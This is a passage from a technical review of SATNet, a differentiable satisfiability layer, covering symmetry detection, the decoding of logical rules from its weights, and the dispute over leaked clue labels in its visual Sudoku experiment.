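- X and Y are in the same column, in different columns of one stack, or in different stacks
- a and b are the same digit or different digits

This gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible weights. Six belong to pairs that break a rule of Sudoku by putting two digits in one cell or the same digit twice in a row, column or box. Another links each variable to itself and has no effect, because the vectors have a fixed length. The other 11 belong to allowed pairs.

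The symmetries therefore supply much of the structure of Sudoku in advance. Training only has to determine which kinds of pairs conflict and how strongly to push their vectors apart. It uses ordinary gradient descent, summing the gradients of all entries that share a weight.

Lim and colleagues leave out one symmetry, transposition, which swaps the board's rows with its columns. Including it would reduce the 18 weights to 12. *The Geometry of Logic* (2026) includes transposition but applies the symmetries to the training data instead of the weights. Its training set starts with only 10 puzzles from the SATNet dataset, and each epoch uses a new random rearrangement of each. Training on these rearrangements encourages a network to respect the symmetries but doesn't force it to.

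### Finding the symmetries in half-trained weights

If nobody knows the rules, nobody may know the symmetries either. Lim and colleagues noticed that they appear in ordinary SATNet early in training, when many entries of C settle near the same values. Their SymFind algorithm looks for this pattern:

1. Train SATNet without auxiliary variables for a few epochs (10 for Sudoku) and take its matrix C.
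2. Choose a candidate group of permutations and average C over all of them. This replaces the entries that should be equal with their mean.
3. Measure how much the averaging changed C. A small change means that C already had nearly this symmetry.
4. Among the groups that pass, choose the one that leaves the fewest free weights.

There are too many groups to try them all, so SymFind builds them from smaller parts. It first tests whether all the variables are interchangeable, or whether C stays the same when they all shift in a cycle. It then looks for ways to split the variables into separate blocks, or to arrange them in a grid with separate symmetries along each axis, and repeats the search on each part. In Sudoku, the 729 variables form a 9 by 9 by 9 grid of rows, columns and digits.

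A final step tests each part of the group on validation examples and keeps only the parts that improve accuracy enough. SymSATNet then continues training from the averaged weights.

SymFind recovered all the Sudoku symmetries described above in each of 10 trials. In a separate test on random symmetric matrices with added noise, it found the exact group in 60% to 94% of cases, depending on the group.

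The timing matters, however, because in several of 30 Sudoku runs the weights were most symmetric after about 5 to 10 epochs and then became less so, with no clear effect on the loss. Lim and colleagues could see this because they already knew the correct symmetries. They also adjusted SymFind's thresholds to the amount of noise in the data. Someone working on an unknown puzzle would know neither the symmetries nor the noise level, so choosing the timing and thresholds would be harder.

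### Sudoku and Rubik's cube results

Lim and colleagues also tested SymSATNet on a Rubik's cube with five missing stickers: two on corner pieces, two on edge pieces and one in the center of a face. The task is to fill in the missing colors so that the cube is solvable. The symmetries come from turning the cube's layers, which keeps a solvable cube solvable, and from recoloring it in ways that match a rotation of the whole cube. These symmetries reduce C to 48 free weights.

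The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved, averaged over 10 runs and using the best epoch of each.

| Version | Sudoku, training | Sudoku, test | Cube, training | Cube, test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SATNet, no auxiliary variables | 93.5 | 88.1 | 99.4 | 55.7 |
| SATNet, 300 auxiliary variables | 99.8 | 97.9 | 99.8 | 56.5 |
| SymSATNet, symmetries given | 98.8 | 99.2 | 67.1 | 66.9 |
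| SymSATNet, symmetries given, 300 auxiliary variables | 99.2 | 99.3 | 69.6 | 67.6 |
| SymSATNet, symmetries detected | 99.3 | 99.5 | 70.2 | 68.1 |

On Sudoku, auxiliary variables add almost 10 points to ordinary SATNet's test score but make almost no difference to SymSATNet. The basic SymSATNet trained in 43 minutes, compared with two and a half hours for SATNet with auxiliary variables. The rise from 99.2% with hand-supplied symmetries to 99.5% with SymFind may come from the partly trained starting weights, or from chance, since the confidence intervals overlap. It can't come from better symmetries, because SymFind found exactly the ones that Lim and colleagues had supplied.

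Ordinary SATNet clearly overfitted the cube data, fitting nearly all the training cubes but failing on almost half of the new ones. SymSATNet scored about the same on both sets, so the symmetries removed the overfitting, but it got a third of the training cubes wrong, which makes the 11-point gain less impressive. It may have struggled because solvability depends partly on parity across many pieces, which pairwise weights can't express without auxiliary variables. However, adding 300 of these variables helped very little.

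SymFind also had more trouble with the cube. It found the symmetries of the centers and corners but never the correct ones for the 12 edge pieces, where the entries of C didn't form clear clusters. The validation step often removed the mistaken parts, and the remaining symmetries were enough to reach 68.1%.

### Noisy examples and harder puzzles

In the noise test, Lim and colleagues changed up to three values at random in each training example. SymSATNet with given symmetries was the most robust version on both puzzles, and its accuracy hardly changed. This makes sense because each of its 18 Sudoku weights combines evidence from about 29,500 entries of C on average, so isolated errors tend to cancel out.

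With detected symmetries, SymSATNet beat ordinary SATNet on noisy cubes but only matched the version with auxiliary variables on noisy Sudoku. The Sudoku result is a little puzzling, since SymFind still recovered the full Sudoku symmetries from the noisy data. The cause may be the starting weights, which came from a SATNet trained on the same errors.

Another experiment trained each system on easier puzzles and tested it on harder ones. The Sudoku training boards had either 21 or 31 blank cells, and the test boards had 41. For the cube, the training examples had either three or four missing stickers, and the test examples had five. SymSATNet with given symmetries did best in all four combinations of training and test difficulty.

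The version with detected symmetries did well in three of them but poorly when it trained on cubes with three missing stickers. In three of five trials, ordinary SATNet learned nothing from these cubes, so its weights contained no symmetries for SymFind to detect.

"Hard" is relative here, since a Sudoku board with 41 blanks has 40 clues, more than the average of 36.2 in the original SATNet dataset. The test shows that SymSATNet can handle more blanks than it trained on, but it doesn't include boards with close to 17 clues, where ordinary SATNet's accuracy dropped.

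## Reading logical rules out of SATNet's weights

The symmetries that Lim and colleagues found in SATNet's weights show which pairs of variables the rules treat alike, but they aren't rules that a person could read or a conventional solver could use. Wang and colleagues described SATNet as learning the "logical structure" of a problem, so usable rules ought to be somewhere in the weights. In *Learning Reliable Logical Rules with SATNet*, Li and colleagues failed to find such rules in S, whose rows act as clauses, but found them in C = SᵀS, whose entries each link two variables.

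### Why the rows of S aren't clauses

A matrix of logical clauses contains only −1, 0 and +1, while training fills S with arbitrary numbers. Li and colleagues first tried rounding these numbers. They trained SATNet on 4 by 4 Sudoku until it solved 99.89% of the test puzzles, then set the small weights in S to 0 and the rest to −1 or +1. They tried every possible threshold for "small" and gave each resulting set of clauses to an exact MAXSAT solver, but the solver didn't solve any test puzzles with any of the sets.

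One likely reason is that many different matrices S produce exactly the same layer. The solver uses S only through C, and C stays the same if the rows of S are rotated into each other. For example, the clauses (a or b) and (a or not b) together mean that a is true and b can be anything. With the columns in the order t, a, b, their rows are

(−1, 1, 1) and (−1, 1, −1)

The sum and the difference of these rows, each divided by √2, are

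(−√2, √2, 0) and (0, 0, √2)

Both pairs of rows give the same C, so SATNet behaves identically with either, and the training loss does not favor the readable one. After rounding, the second pair looks like the clauses (a) and (b), even though the original rules never required b to be true.

Li and colleagues also tried the reverse, putting the true rules of 4 by 4 Sudoku into S by hand. SATNet then solved only 53.95% of the test puzzles, although an exact solver would solve them all from the same clauses. Long clauses may be part of the problem, since Wang and Kolter note that the relaxation is much looser for clauses with more than two literals.

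### Parity, where the clauses cancel out

For parity, the true clauses are completely useless to the relaxed solver, as the earlier "exclusive or" example showed. The reason lies in the matrix S, which has one row for each clause:

| Clause | t | a | b | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a or b or not c | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| a or not b or c | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| not a or b or c | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
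| not a or not b or not c | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The entry of C for two variables is the sum of the row-by-row products of their columns. For a and b this is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, and for t and a it is −1 − 1 + 1 + 1 = 0. The other four pairs also give 0. Each column multiplied by itself in the same way gives 4, so C is 4 times the identity matrix.

The diagonal entries don't affect the solution. Because all the other entries are zero, the solver's update gives c no direction to move in, so the output for c stays at its random starting value.

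SATNet still learned parity perfectly from examples, so the problem comes from translating the rule clause by clause, not from the layer. The single row a + b − c − 2d − t, where d is an auxiliary variable, avoids this problem.

### Reading C as a list of equalities

The layer minimizes the sum of cᵢⱼ vᵢ·vⱼ over all pairs of vectors. If two variables are definitely true or false, vᵢ·vⱼ is 1 when they are equal and −1 when they differ. Li and colleagues therefore read each entry of C as a statement about whether two variables should be equal. They call this reading "maximum equality":

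maximize Σ −2cᵢⱼ × [1 if variables i and j are equal, otherwise 0]

The factor of 2 appears because vᵢ·vⱼ changes by 2 when variables i and j go from different to equal, while the bracket changes by 1. A negative entry of C rewards equality, and a positive entry penalizes it. Entries that involve t reward or penalize setting a variable to true.

A clause with two literals becomes three weighted equalities. For (a or b) with any positive weight w, they are

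−w (a = b), +w (a = t), +w (b = t)

| a | b | a = b | a = t | b = t | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| true | true | −w | w | w | w |
| true | false | 0 | w | 0 | w |
| false | true | 0 | 0 | w | w |
| false | false | −w | 0 | 0 | −w |

The three assignments that satisfy the clause each score w, and the one that breaks it scores 2w less. Negating b reverses the signs of the two equalities that contain it, so the clause (a or not b) becomes +w (a = b), +w (a = t), −w (b = t).

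Goemans and Williamson's relaxation uses the same three-term form. *Inferring AS Relationships* applies that relaxation to connections between internet networks and describes the form physically as three forces of equal strength. Two pull a and b toward the truth direction, and the third pushes a and b apart.

### Why equalities can express any propositional rule

Longer clauses need auxiliary variables. For (x or y or z), a standard construction adds one variable, d, and uses ten clauses with at most two literals:

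- (x), (y), (z), (d)
- (not x or not y), (not x or not z), (not y or not z)
- (x or not d), (y or not d), (z or not d)

If an assignment satisfies the original clause, meaning at least one of x, y and z is true, some value of d satisfies seven of the new clauses. Otherwise, no value of d satisfies more than six. A clause with one literal, such as (x), is the equality x = t.

Clauses with four or more literals can first be split into shorter ones. For example, (w or x or y or z) becomes (w or x or e) and (not e or y or z), where e is another auxiliary variable. Since any propositional formula can be written as clauses, equalities can express any propositional rule with enough auxiliary variables. Li and colleagues prove this more briefly by citing the result that MAXSAT with two-literal clauses is NP-complete.

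The proof concerns what C can express. It doesn't guarantee that training will find the right weights or that the relaxed solver will find the right answer. S also needs enough rows. Any symmetric C can be written as SᵀS if its diagonal entries are raised enough, which doesn't change the solution, but S may then need about as many rows as there are vectors. The original Sudoku layer has far fewer rows.

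In a direct test, Li and colleagues converted the parity rule to two-literal clauses, then to equalities, and put the result into C. SATNet solved parity perfectly with these weights.

### From equalities to a solver's input

Exact solvers don't usually accept weighted equalities, so Li and colleagues convert them to weighted MAXSAT. This is partial MAXSAT with a weight on each soft clause, and the solver maximizes the total weight of the soft clauses it satisfies. For each equality w (a = b), the conversion adds a new variable d that represents "a equals b":

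| Weight | Hard clauses | Soft clause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| w above 0 | (not a or b or not d), (a or not b or not d) | (d), with weight w |
| w below 0 | (not a or not b or d), (a or b or d) | (not d), with weight −w |

The solver scores higher by making d true if the weight is positive, and by making d false if it is negative. The hard clauses allow d to be true only if a and b are equal, and false only if they differ.

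Each pair of variables produces three clauses, so the formula grows with the square of the number of variables. Even without auxiliary variables, 4 by 4 Sudoku has 64 variables plus t, which makes 2,080 pairs and 6,240 clauses, while a person could write the same rules in 240 clauses.

To shrink the formula, Li and colleagues built a variant called SATNet* that learns C directly. After each epoch, it sets the smallest entries of C to zero, for example those below a fifth of the average size. On 4 by 4 Sudoku, about 53% of the entries were zero in the end, and accuracy was 99.90%, essentially the same as ordinary SATNet's.

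### When two sets of rules count as equivalent

The decoded formula has numerical weights and extra variables, so it will never match the official rules line by line. Li and colleagues instead compare the answers that the two sets of rules give, using two definitions:

- **Unique functional equivalence:** whenever the true rules allow exactly one way to complete the given values, the decoded formula has a single best solution, and it is the same one.
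- **General functional equivalence:** whenever the true rules allow at least one way to complete the given values, every best solution of the decoded formula is legal.

Only the general definition covers a Sudoku with too few clues to determine the answer. Even then, the decoded formula may favor some legal boards over others. Neither definition covers contradictory clues, such as two 3s in the same row.

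For 4 by 4 Sudoku, unique equivalence can be checked by going through the 85,632 puzzles that have a unique solution and no unnecessary clues. Puzzles with additional clues need no separate check, because adding a correct clue only rules out alternatives to a board that was already the best.

Checking general equivalence this way would take far too long, so Li and colleagues use a sufficient condition instead. If every legal assignment scores above some threshold and every illegal one scores below it, the highest-scoring assignment must be legal whenever a legal one exists.

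Some correct formulas fail this test. In the parity row a + b − c − 2d − t, suppose a and b are both true. The right answer, c false, gives a squared length of 0 if d is true but 16 if d is false. The wrong answer, c true, gives 4 if d is true. The row always leads to the right answer when the solver can choose d, but no threshold on the squared length separates right assignments from wrong ones.

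### The decoded rules of small problems

On 4 by 4 Sudoku, the exact solver Gurobi solved every test puzzle when given the formulas decoded from either SATNet or SATNet*. Li and colleagues then verified the formulas' unique functional equivalence with the true rules. SATNet's own accuracy was 99.89%, or about nine mistakes on roughly 8,560 test puzzles. Since the decoded formulas solve all of these puzzles, the mistakes must come from SATNet's approximate solver.

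The result is weaker as evidence that SATNet can learn rules from few examples. There are only 288 completed 4 by 4 boards, and the training set had about 77,000 puzzles, so the solution to every test puzzle had almost certainly appeared many times in training, even though the sets of clues were new.

For parity, binary addition and counting, the possible inputs were few enough to check exhaustively, and the decoded rules met the general definition.

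Once the rules are in this form, a user can add known rules, either as extra clauses in the formula or as extra weights in C. The two methods are equivalent for an exact solver because the weights of repeated equalities add up. For example, to forbid a cell from holding both a 3 and a 4, the user raises the entry of C that links the two variables and the two entries that link them to t, all by the same amount.

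Li and colleagues added the rule that no cell can hold two digits. When they added it to the 4 by 4 formula as clauses, the formula passed the threshold test, which established general equivalence. When they added it to C as weights, SATNet* solved every test puzzle without an exact solver. The approximate solver evidently needed the extra rule to solve these puzzles, although an exact solver didn't.

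Li and colleagues call their decoded rules interpretable. This seems fair if it means that another program can use and check them, but a person cannot easily read thousands of weighted clauses. The verification also requires the true rules for comparison. Where nobody knows the true rules, a user could still run the decoded formula in an exact solver, but could not confirm it in this way.

### Where SATNet's errors on 9 by 9 boards come from

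The formula decoded for full-size Sudoku had hundreds of thousands of clauses, and neither Gurobi nor a specialized MAXSAT solver could verify it or find a counterexample in several hours. SATNet* didn't help, because it trained more slowly and its formula was about as large.

Li and colleagues could still use the formula to score individual boards. In this rerun, SATNet solved 88.3% of the 1,000 test boards and failed on about 117. For each failure, they compared the score of SATNet's answer with that of the correct board, with the auxiliary variables held fixed. The wrong answer always had the lower score.

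In every failure, then, SATNet missed a better solution to its own rules. Either the updates stopped before reaching the best arrangement of the vectors, or converting the vectors to true and false values lost the answer. The comparison doesn't separate these two causes.

It also doesn't show that the learned rules are correct. A third board, also wrong, might score higher than both, and only an exact search could rule that out. The evidence that SATNet's errors come from its solver is therefore conclusive for 4 by 4 Sudoku but only suggestive for 9 by 9.

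Learned rules are also hard to separate from solving, because weights that are equivalent for an exact solver can give SATNet very different results. For example, the hand-written clauses that led to 53.95% were correct.

### Later systems with shorter rules

*Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving* describes the decoded 9 by 9 problems as unsolvable. Its own system treats each cell as a variable with nine possible values and learns a table of costs for every pair of cells, rather than using SATNet's weights. To turn the costs into rules, a procedure called hardening goes through them from highest to lowest and forbids any combination of values that never occurs in the training data, until it reaches a contradiction. On Sudoku, this recovered exactly the 810 constraints between cells that share a row, column or box.

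In *Neuro-symbolic Learning Yielding Logical Constraints*, Li, Huang and colleagues learned explicit constraints on how many variables in a group are true. After they removed redundant constraints, 324 remained, which matched the true rules one to one. They avoided semidefinite relaxation partly because recovering exact true/false values from it is still an open problem.

| Form of the 9 by 9 rules | Number of statements |
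| --- | --- |
| Clauses decoded from SATNet | hundreds of thousands |
| Hand-written clauses | 8,829 |
| Constraints between pairs of cells | 810 |
| Constraints on the number of true variables | 324 |

The 324 constraints would also fit in SATNet's matrix S, with one row each. If exactly one of nine variables must be true, the row has a 1 for each variable and a 7 for t, because one +1 and eight −1s add up to −7. When every variable is definitely true or false, the rows' weighted sums are all zero only on a legal board, so Sudoku doesn't strictly need auxiliary variables.

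But the relaxed problem has other solutions. Nine vectors can each point slightly away from "false" in different directions and still add up to −7t, which gives every digit in a cell a probability of about 0.22. SATNet could therefore leave a cell undecided even with a short and exactly correct set of rules.

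## SATNet on images: leaked labels and the repair

In the parity and Sudoku tests described so far, SATNet received its clues as correct symbols. In the experiment that made it well known, Wang and colleagues used pictures instead, training a digit classifier and a SATNet layer together. The system solved most of their visual Sudoku test boards. A year later, Chang and colleagues found that the training procedure had given the classifier the correct labels for the clue images, and that the system solved no boards when trained without them. Topan and colleagues then found a way to train it successfully without those labels.

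### The 2019 experiment

Wang and colleagues put a convolutional network based on LeNet, a classic digit classifier, in front of the same SATNet layer they had used for symbolic Sudoku. They trained both parts on 9,000 boards with a single cross-entropy loss. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was 0.002 for the SATNet layer and only 0.00001 for the classifier.

For comparison, they connected the same kind of digit classifier to the ten-layer convolutional networks from the symbolic test. The table shows the percentage of visual boards solved.

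| Network after the digit classifier | Training | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional | 0.31 | 0 |
| Convolutional, with mask | 89 | 0.1 |
| SATNet | 93.6 | 63.2 |

The second network memorized most of its training boards and solved about one new board in a thousand. SATNet scored 63.2%, which was 85% of the 74.7% that Wang and colleagues considered the best possible with their classifier. They concluded that the system had learned the rules directly from pictures, which earlier designs could not do. The paper received an honorable mention for best paper at ICML 2019, a leading machine learning conference.

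### How the clue labels reached the classifier

Chang and colleagues found the problem in the published code. The label for each training example is the completed board, and the loss compared all 81 cells of the output with it, including the clues. The loss therefore splits into two sums:

loss = Σ BCE(zᵢ, lᵢ) over clue variables + Σ BCE(zₒ, lₒ) over blank-cell variables

Here z is the system's output, l is the label, and BCE is binary cross-entropy, the version of cross-entropy for a single true/false variable.

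In symbolic Sudoku, the first sum is always zero because the inputs are the correct clues and SATNet copies them to the output unchanged. With images, SATNet copies the classifier's probabilities instead, so the first sum trains the digit classifier with ordinary supervision, by comparing its prediction for every clue with the correct digit.

The solution is to mask the output as well as the input. Chang and colleagues illustrate this with five variables whose correct values are 1, 0, 0, 1 and 0. The first three are inputs and the last two are outputs.

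| | Values | Mask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 0 0 |
| Output | 0 0 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 1 1 |

Values outside a mask are placeholders. The original code used the input mask but not the output mask, so the loss covered all five variables.

Suppose the classifier gives the first three variables probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Without the output mask, they add −ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 − ln 0.7, or about 2.66, to the loss. The derivative with respect to the first probability is −1/0.2 = −5, so training pushes it toward 1, whatever rules the SATNet layer contains. With the output mask, the classifier receives gradients only from the last two variables, and these pass through the layer's rules.

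The leaked signal is the direct gradient discussed under step 6 of the backward pass. Wang and colleagues' general formula for the layer correctly includes this term, but in visual Sudoku it supplied about 326,000 digit labels, one for each clue on the 9,000 training boards.

The 63.2% is still a valid test score because the system had no labels when it solved the test boards. But the comparison with the convolutional networks was uneven. Their outputs for the clue cells passed through ten more layers, so labels for those cells could not train the digit classifier nearly as directly.

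### Training without the leaked labels

Chang and colleagues reran the experiment with ten random seeds, which determine the starting weights. Once they masked the clue cells in the output, every run solved 0% of training and test boards, and the classifier never identified digits better than chance.

The likely cause is the chicken-and-egg problem described earlier. At the start of training, the classifier passes meaningless clues to the SATNet layer, and the gradients it receives back don't reflect any real rules.

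Training was unreliable even with the leaked labels. Only two of the ten seeds worked, reaching 93.2% and 91.7% on the training boards, while the other eight solved none. The average test score across all ten seeds was 11.9%. If the eight failed runs also scored zero on the test boards, the two successful ones averaged about 59.5%, close to the original result.

In the successful runs, the classifier spent a few epochs learning to read digits while the board score stayed at zero, and then the SATNet layer began to solve puzzles. In most of the failed runs, the classifier took much longer to learn, and the board score stayed at zero even afterward.

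Chang and colleagues recommend that anyone who has labels for the clues train the classifier on them first. A classifier with 99.2% accuracy reads every clue correctly on about 75% of boards, and SATNet solved 97.6% of boards when given correct clues. Combining the two should therefore solve about 73% of visual boards, more than the 63.2% solved when they were trained together.

### Two meanings of "end-to-end"

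Two of the four NeurIPS 2020 reviewers of the paper by Chang and colleagues objected that the SATNet paper had never claimed to solve symbol grounding. They took "end-to-end" to mean that gradients could pass through every part of the system, which the visual test did show. One of them also rejected the word "leakage", since the finished system doesn't use the labels to make predictions. Another reviewer thought the finding partly invalidated the SATNet paper's main claim. The organizers accepted Chang and colleagues' paper but asked for clearer claims and framing.

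The published version separates end-to-end gradient-based optimization, in which every part is differentiable, from end-to-end learning, in which no intermediate step needs labels. Wang and colleagues demonstrated only the first, but they encouraged the stronger reading by describing SATNet in their abstract as learning "in a minimally supervised fashion". Later work has also used the stricter standard. *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving*, for example, describes its system as solving the grounding problem "without cheating".

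The distinction affects whether a differentiable layer is worth having. If the digits need labels anyway, a person can train the classifier separately and pass its output to any rule learner. Topan and colleagues note that some non-differentiable rule learners outperform SATNet. One reviewer replied that a conventional solver is no substitute when nobody knows the rules. That is true, but it doesn't show that the classifier and the rule learner must be trained together.

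A reviewer also suggested that misread clues could explain the failed seeds. In a bad run the classifier reached about 90% accuracy, so it would read every clue correctly on only about 2% of boards (0.9^36.2). This would explain a very low score, but probably not eight runs that solved no training boards. It also doesn't explain why training often failed in a much simpler test that scored single images.

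### A test with one digit at a time

Chang and colleagues called this test the MNIST mapping problem. A classifier takes one image of a digit from 0 to 9 and produces ten probabilities, which become the inputs of a SATNet layer with ten output variables. The layer has to turn on the output variable for that digit, and only the outputs are labeled.

The classifier and the layer must use the same code. If the classifier uses its fourth output for a 7, the layer must connect its fourth input to the output variable for 7. Any of the 10! (about 3.6 million) possible codes works. This task is much easier than visual Sudoku because the label directly identifies the digit in the image, whereas the label of a blank cell gives only indirect evidence about the clues. The researchers set the pass mark at 99%, which ordinary classifiers can reach on MNIST.

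Replacing the SATNet layer with two ordinary network layers gave an average accuracy of 72.1% over ten runs. Three runs failed (scored 12% or less), so the other seven must have averaged about 98%. The low average therefore reflects unreliable training more than poor accuracy.

SATNet's results depended heavily on the learning rates. The table shows average test accuracy in percent, with the number of failed runs out of ten in brackets.

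| SATNet layer's learning rate | Classifier at 0.001 | Classifier at 0.0001 | Classifier at 0.00001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 19.9 (9) | 90.0 (1) | 96.3 (0) |
| 0.0001 | 17.4 (8) | 74.6 (0) | 96.1 (0) |
| 0.00001 | 14.8 (9) | 31.7 (5) | 72.4 (0) |

In every row, a lower learning rate for the classifier gave better results. Chang and colleagues explain that the classifier can't learn anything useful without the SATNet layer, so it gains nothing by learning faster than the layer. The original visual Sudoku experiment already used a much lower learning rate for the classifier, so this change alone could not have fixed it.

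Two more changes raised SATNet's accuracy above the pass mark. The researchers first trained the classifier with plain gradient descent instead of Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, and accuracy rose from 96.3% to 98.6%. They then replaced the classifier's softmax output, which forces the ten probabilities to add up to 1, with a sigmoid output, which computes each probability separately. This raised accuracy to 99.1%. With the smaller LeNet classifier, the sigmoid helped much more, raising average accuracy from 63.3% with four failures to 98.8% with none.

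As mentioned earlier, the layer also needs enough rows for its auxiliary variables. The table gives the results, again with failed runs in brackets:

| Rows | 200 auxiliary variables | 400 auxiliary variables | 800 auxiliary variables |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 86.2 (1) | 45.0 (4) | 35.8 (6) |
| 200 | 95.8 (0) | 45.3 (4) | 33.2 (5) |
| 400 | 96.0 (0) | 91.8 (0) | 69.4 (3) |

A reviewer suggested using as many rows as there are output and auxiliary variables combined. Chang and colleagues found this a good rule of thumb, though not always the best choice. By that rule, the Sudoku layer should have about 700 rows for a typical board instead of 600.

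The gap between 99.1% and 72.1% is weak evidence that a logic layer helps, because the researchers tuned SATNet through several rounds but report only one setting for the ordinary network. The test is more useful for checking that a layer can be trained at all. Passing it was not enough for the harder task of visual Sudoku, where every version the researchers tried failed without the clue labels.

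Topan and colleagues trained a system on the masked task using the same dataset of only 9,000 examples. The year before, one reviewer couldn't think of any way to do this with so few examples.

### Why the rules can't name the digits

A digit classifier has to learn to group images of the same digit and to match each group to the correct digit. The rules of Sudoku don't determine which digit goes with which group.

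Suppose a classifier sorts the clue images perfectly into nine groups but numbers the groups at random. Topan and colleagues show what a perfect Sudoku solver might then produce for one row of a board:

| Version | The row |
| --- | --- |
| Group numbers | 1 8 3 9 4 5 7 6 2 |
| Correct digits | 3 7 5 1 2 8 9 4 6 |

Group 1 is always the digit 3, group 8 is always the digit 7, and so on. Both versions are legal, but they differ in every cell, so an ordinary loss would score the solver's correct solution as completely wrong.

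Swapping digits throughout a legal board keeps it legal, so the rules alone can't determine which of the 9! = 362,880 ways to assign nine digits to nine groups is correct.

The labels of the blank cells provide the missing information. For example, the first three cells in a row of a 4 by 4 puzzle might contain images from groups P, Q and R, while the blank fourth cell has the label 3. The row must contain all four groups, so the blank cell belongs to group S, and S must mean 3, even though no image in group S has a label.

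A system that doesn't know the rule yet can still detect that cells labeled 3 never share a row, column or box with a clue from group S, but often share one with clues from other groups. The system therefore has to learn the groups' names together with the rules, though it can find the groups themselves from the images alone.

### Clustering first, naming later

Topan and colleagues train the system in five steps:

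1. **Clustering.** A network called InfoGAN sorts the digit images into nine groups without any labels.
2. **Distillation.** A smaller classifier learns to reproduce these groups.
3. **Self-grounded training.** The classifier's weights stay fixed while the SATNet layer trains with a special loss that accepts any consistent naming of the groups.
4. **Fine-tuning.** The system fixes the naming it has found, then trains both parts with ordinary cross-entropy on the blank cells.
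5. **Proofreading.** The proofreader layer described earlier, which is optional, trains while everything else stays fixed.

InfoGAN learns to generate images from random numbers, some of which form a code. Its training rewards images from which a second network can recover the code. On MNIST, the values of one part of the code come to correspond to different digits, so the second network can sort real images by digit. In successful runs, it grouped 95.6% of the images correctly.

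Distillation mainly saves time. InfoGAN has about 7.3 million weights and the smaller classifier has about 1 million, which reduced the time per epoch from 602 seconds to 255.

The loss in the third step is called the Symbol Grounding Loss. It starts by measuring how well each group i matches each digit j:

Pᵢⱼ = exp( −BCE(yⱼ, ŷᵢ) )

The list ŷᵢ contains the SATNet layer's probability that each blank cell belongs to group i. The list yⱼ has a 1 for every blank cell labeled j and a 0 for every other blank cell. Because BCE here is an average over the cells, Pᵢⱼ is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the layer gave to the correct answers, assuming that group i means digit j. The loss uses the best match for each group:

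loss = 1 − meanᵢ ( maxⱼ Pᵢⱼ )

For example, four blank cells might have the labels 3, 7, 3 and 7, and the layer might give group P probabilities of 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1 in these cells. If P means 3, the correct answers are P in the 3 cells and not P in the 7 cells, each with a probability of 0.9, so the match is 0.9. The match is 0.1 if P means 7. The loss for this group uses the better match, so it is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. It would be the same if the layer had found the 7s instead, so the loss rewards a consistent pattern before it is known which digit each group represents.

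Topan and colleagues state that this loss reaches its minimum of zero only if renaming the groups turns the outputs into the correct labels. P is then a permutation matrix, with a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. Their proof has a small gap, because the loss would also be zero if two groups matched the same digit perfectly. This doesn't seem to have been a problem in successful runs, where the learned matrix clearly paired each group with one digit.

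The maximum makes training difficult, so the researchers replace it with the 2-norm, √(Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ²). The proof doesn't cover this version. If the layer gives every group a probability of 1/9 in every cell, each Pᵢⱼ is about 0.71 and the 2-norm is about 2.1, compared with 1 for a perfect answer. As written, the formula therefore gives a lower loss to a layer that has learned nothing than to a perfect one, so minimizing it completely would be a mistake. The researchers found that other replacements for the maximum worked about equally well. They also report that this step overfits quickly and has to be stopped early.

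When it stops, the layer gets only 22.3% of cells right, about twice the rate of guessing. This is apparently enough to identify the names. Each digit fills about 45,000 blank cells in the training set, so even a weak tendency for a group to match its digit is easy to detect.

### Results on ungrounded data

Topan and colleagues compared the repaired system with the original SATNet on both types of training data. The table shows percentages averaged over five runs.

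| System | Training data | Boards solved | Cells right | Clues read correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original SATNet | grounded | 66.5 | 98.8 | 99.0 |
| Original SATNet | ungrounded | 0 | 11.2 | 11.6 |
| Repaired, without proofreader | ungrounded | 62.8 | 98.6 | 98.9 |
| Repaired, with proofreader | ungrounded | 64.8 | 98.4 | 98.9 |

The repaired system came close to the original's score without any labels for the clues. Clustering put 95.6% of images in the right group, but the finished classifier read 98.9% of clues correctly (last column). Distillation probably does not explain the gain, since it slightly reduced accuracy on average. The improvement almost certainly came from training on the blank cells, with gradients passing back to the classifier through the SATNet layer. This is the best evidence from the dispute that SATNet's gradients can train a classifier, although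 the classifier has to be fairly good already.

The proofreader, which initially leaves the classifier's probabilities almost unchanged, contributed less. It raised the repaired system's score by 2.0 points and the original system's visual score by 1.1 points, to 67.6%. Scores varied by about as much between runs, so both gains could be due to chance.

The method depends on accurate clustering. When Topan and colleagues used versions of InfoGAN from different stages of its training, the final score dropped sharply if fewer than about 88% of images were in the right group. At 88%, only about 1% of boards have every clue in the right group (0.88^36.2), so training can succeed even when almost every board contains at least one misgrouped clue. The paper gives the share of fully correct boards as less than 0.1%, which seems to be a slip.

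Four of ten InfoGAN runs ended below the threshold, and Topan and colleagues used only the successful ones in the rest of the pipeline. If the failures counted as zero, the average score would be about 39% instead of 64.8%. A user could probably recognize a failed run without clue labels, because the matrix P would not settle into clear pairs, and could then restart with another seed.

### A coding fix for the failed seeds

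Topan and colleagues reproduced the failures that Chang and colleagues saw in eight of ten runs with leaked labels, then eliminated them with two changes to the code. They fixed a small bug in the GPU version of SATNet's backward pass, and they took the predictions for the clue cells directly from the classifier instead of from the SATNet layer's output. These predictions are the same in both places, but the gradients for the clue labels no longer pass through the layer's code.

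With these changes, the original system's score on grounded data had a standard deviation of only 1.0 point across five runs. The high failure rate is therefore not good evidence that SATNet often fails to connect images with symbols even when it has the labels. The main criticism still holds, because the corrected code also scored zero on ungrounded data.

### The 74.7% ceiling

Wang and colleagues' ceiling of 0.992^36.2 assumes that the classifier reads 99.2% of digits correctly, that its errors are independent, and that one misread clue always makes the board's solution wrong.

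Topan and colleagues dispute the last assumption. If a row contains two 3s, a system can infer that it has probably misread one and still guess the right solution. This is true of some systems, including the solver pipelines that Mulamba and colleagues and Konathala and colleagues tested.

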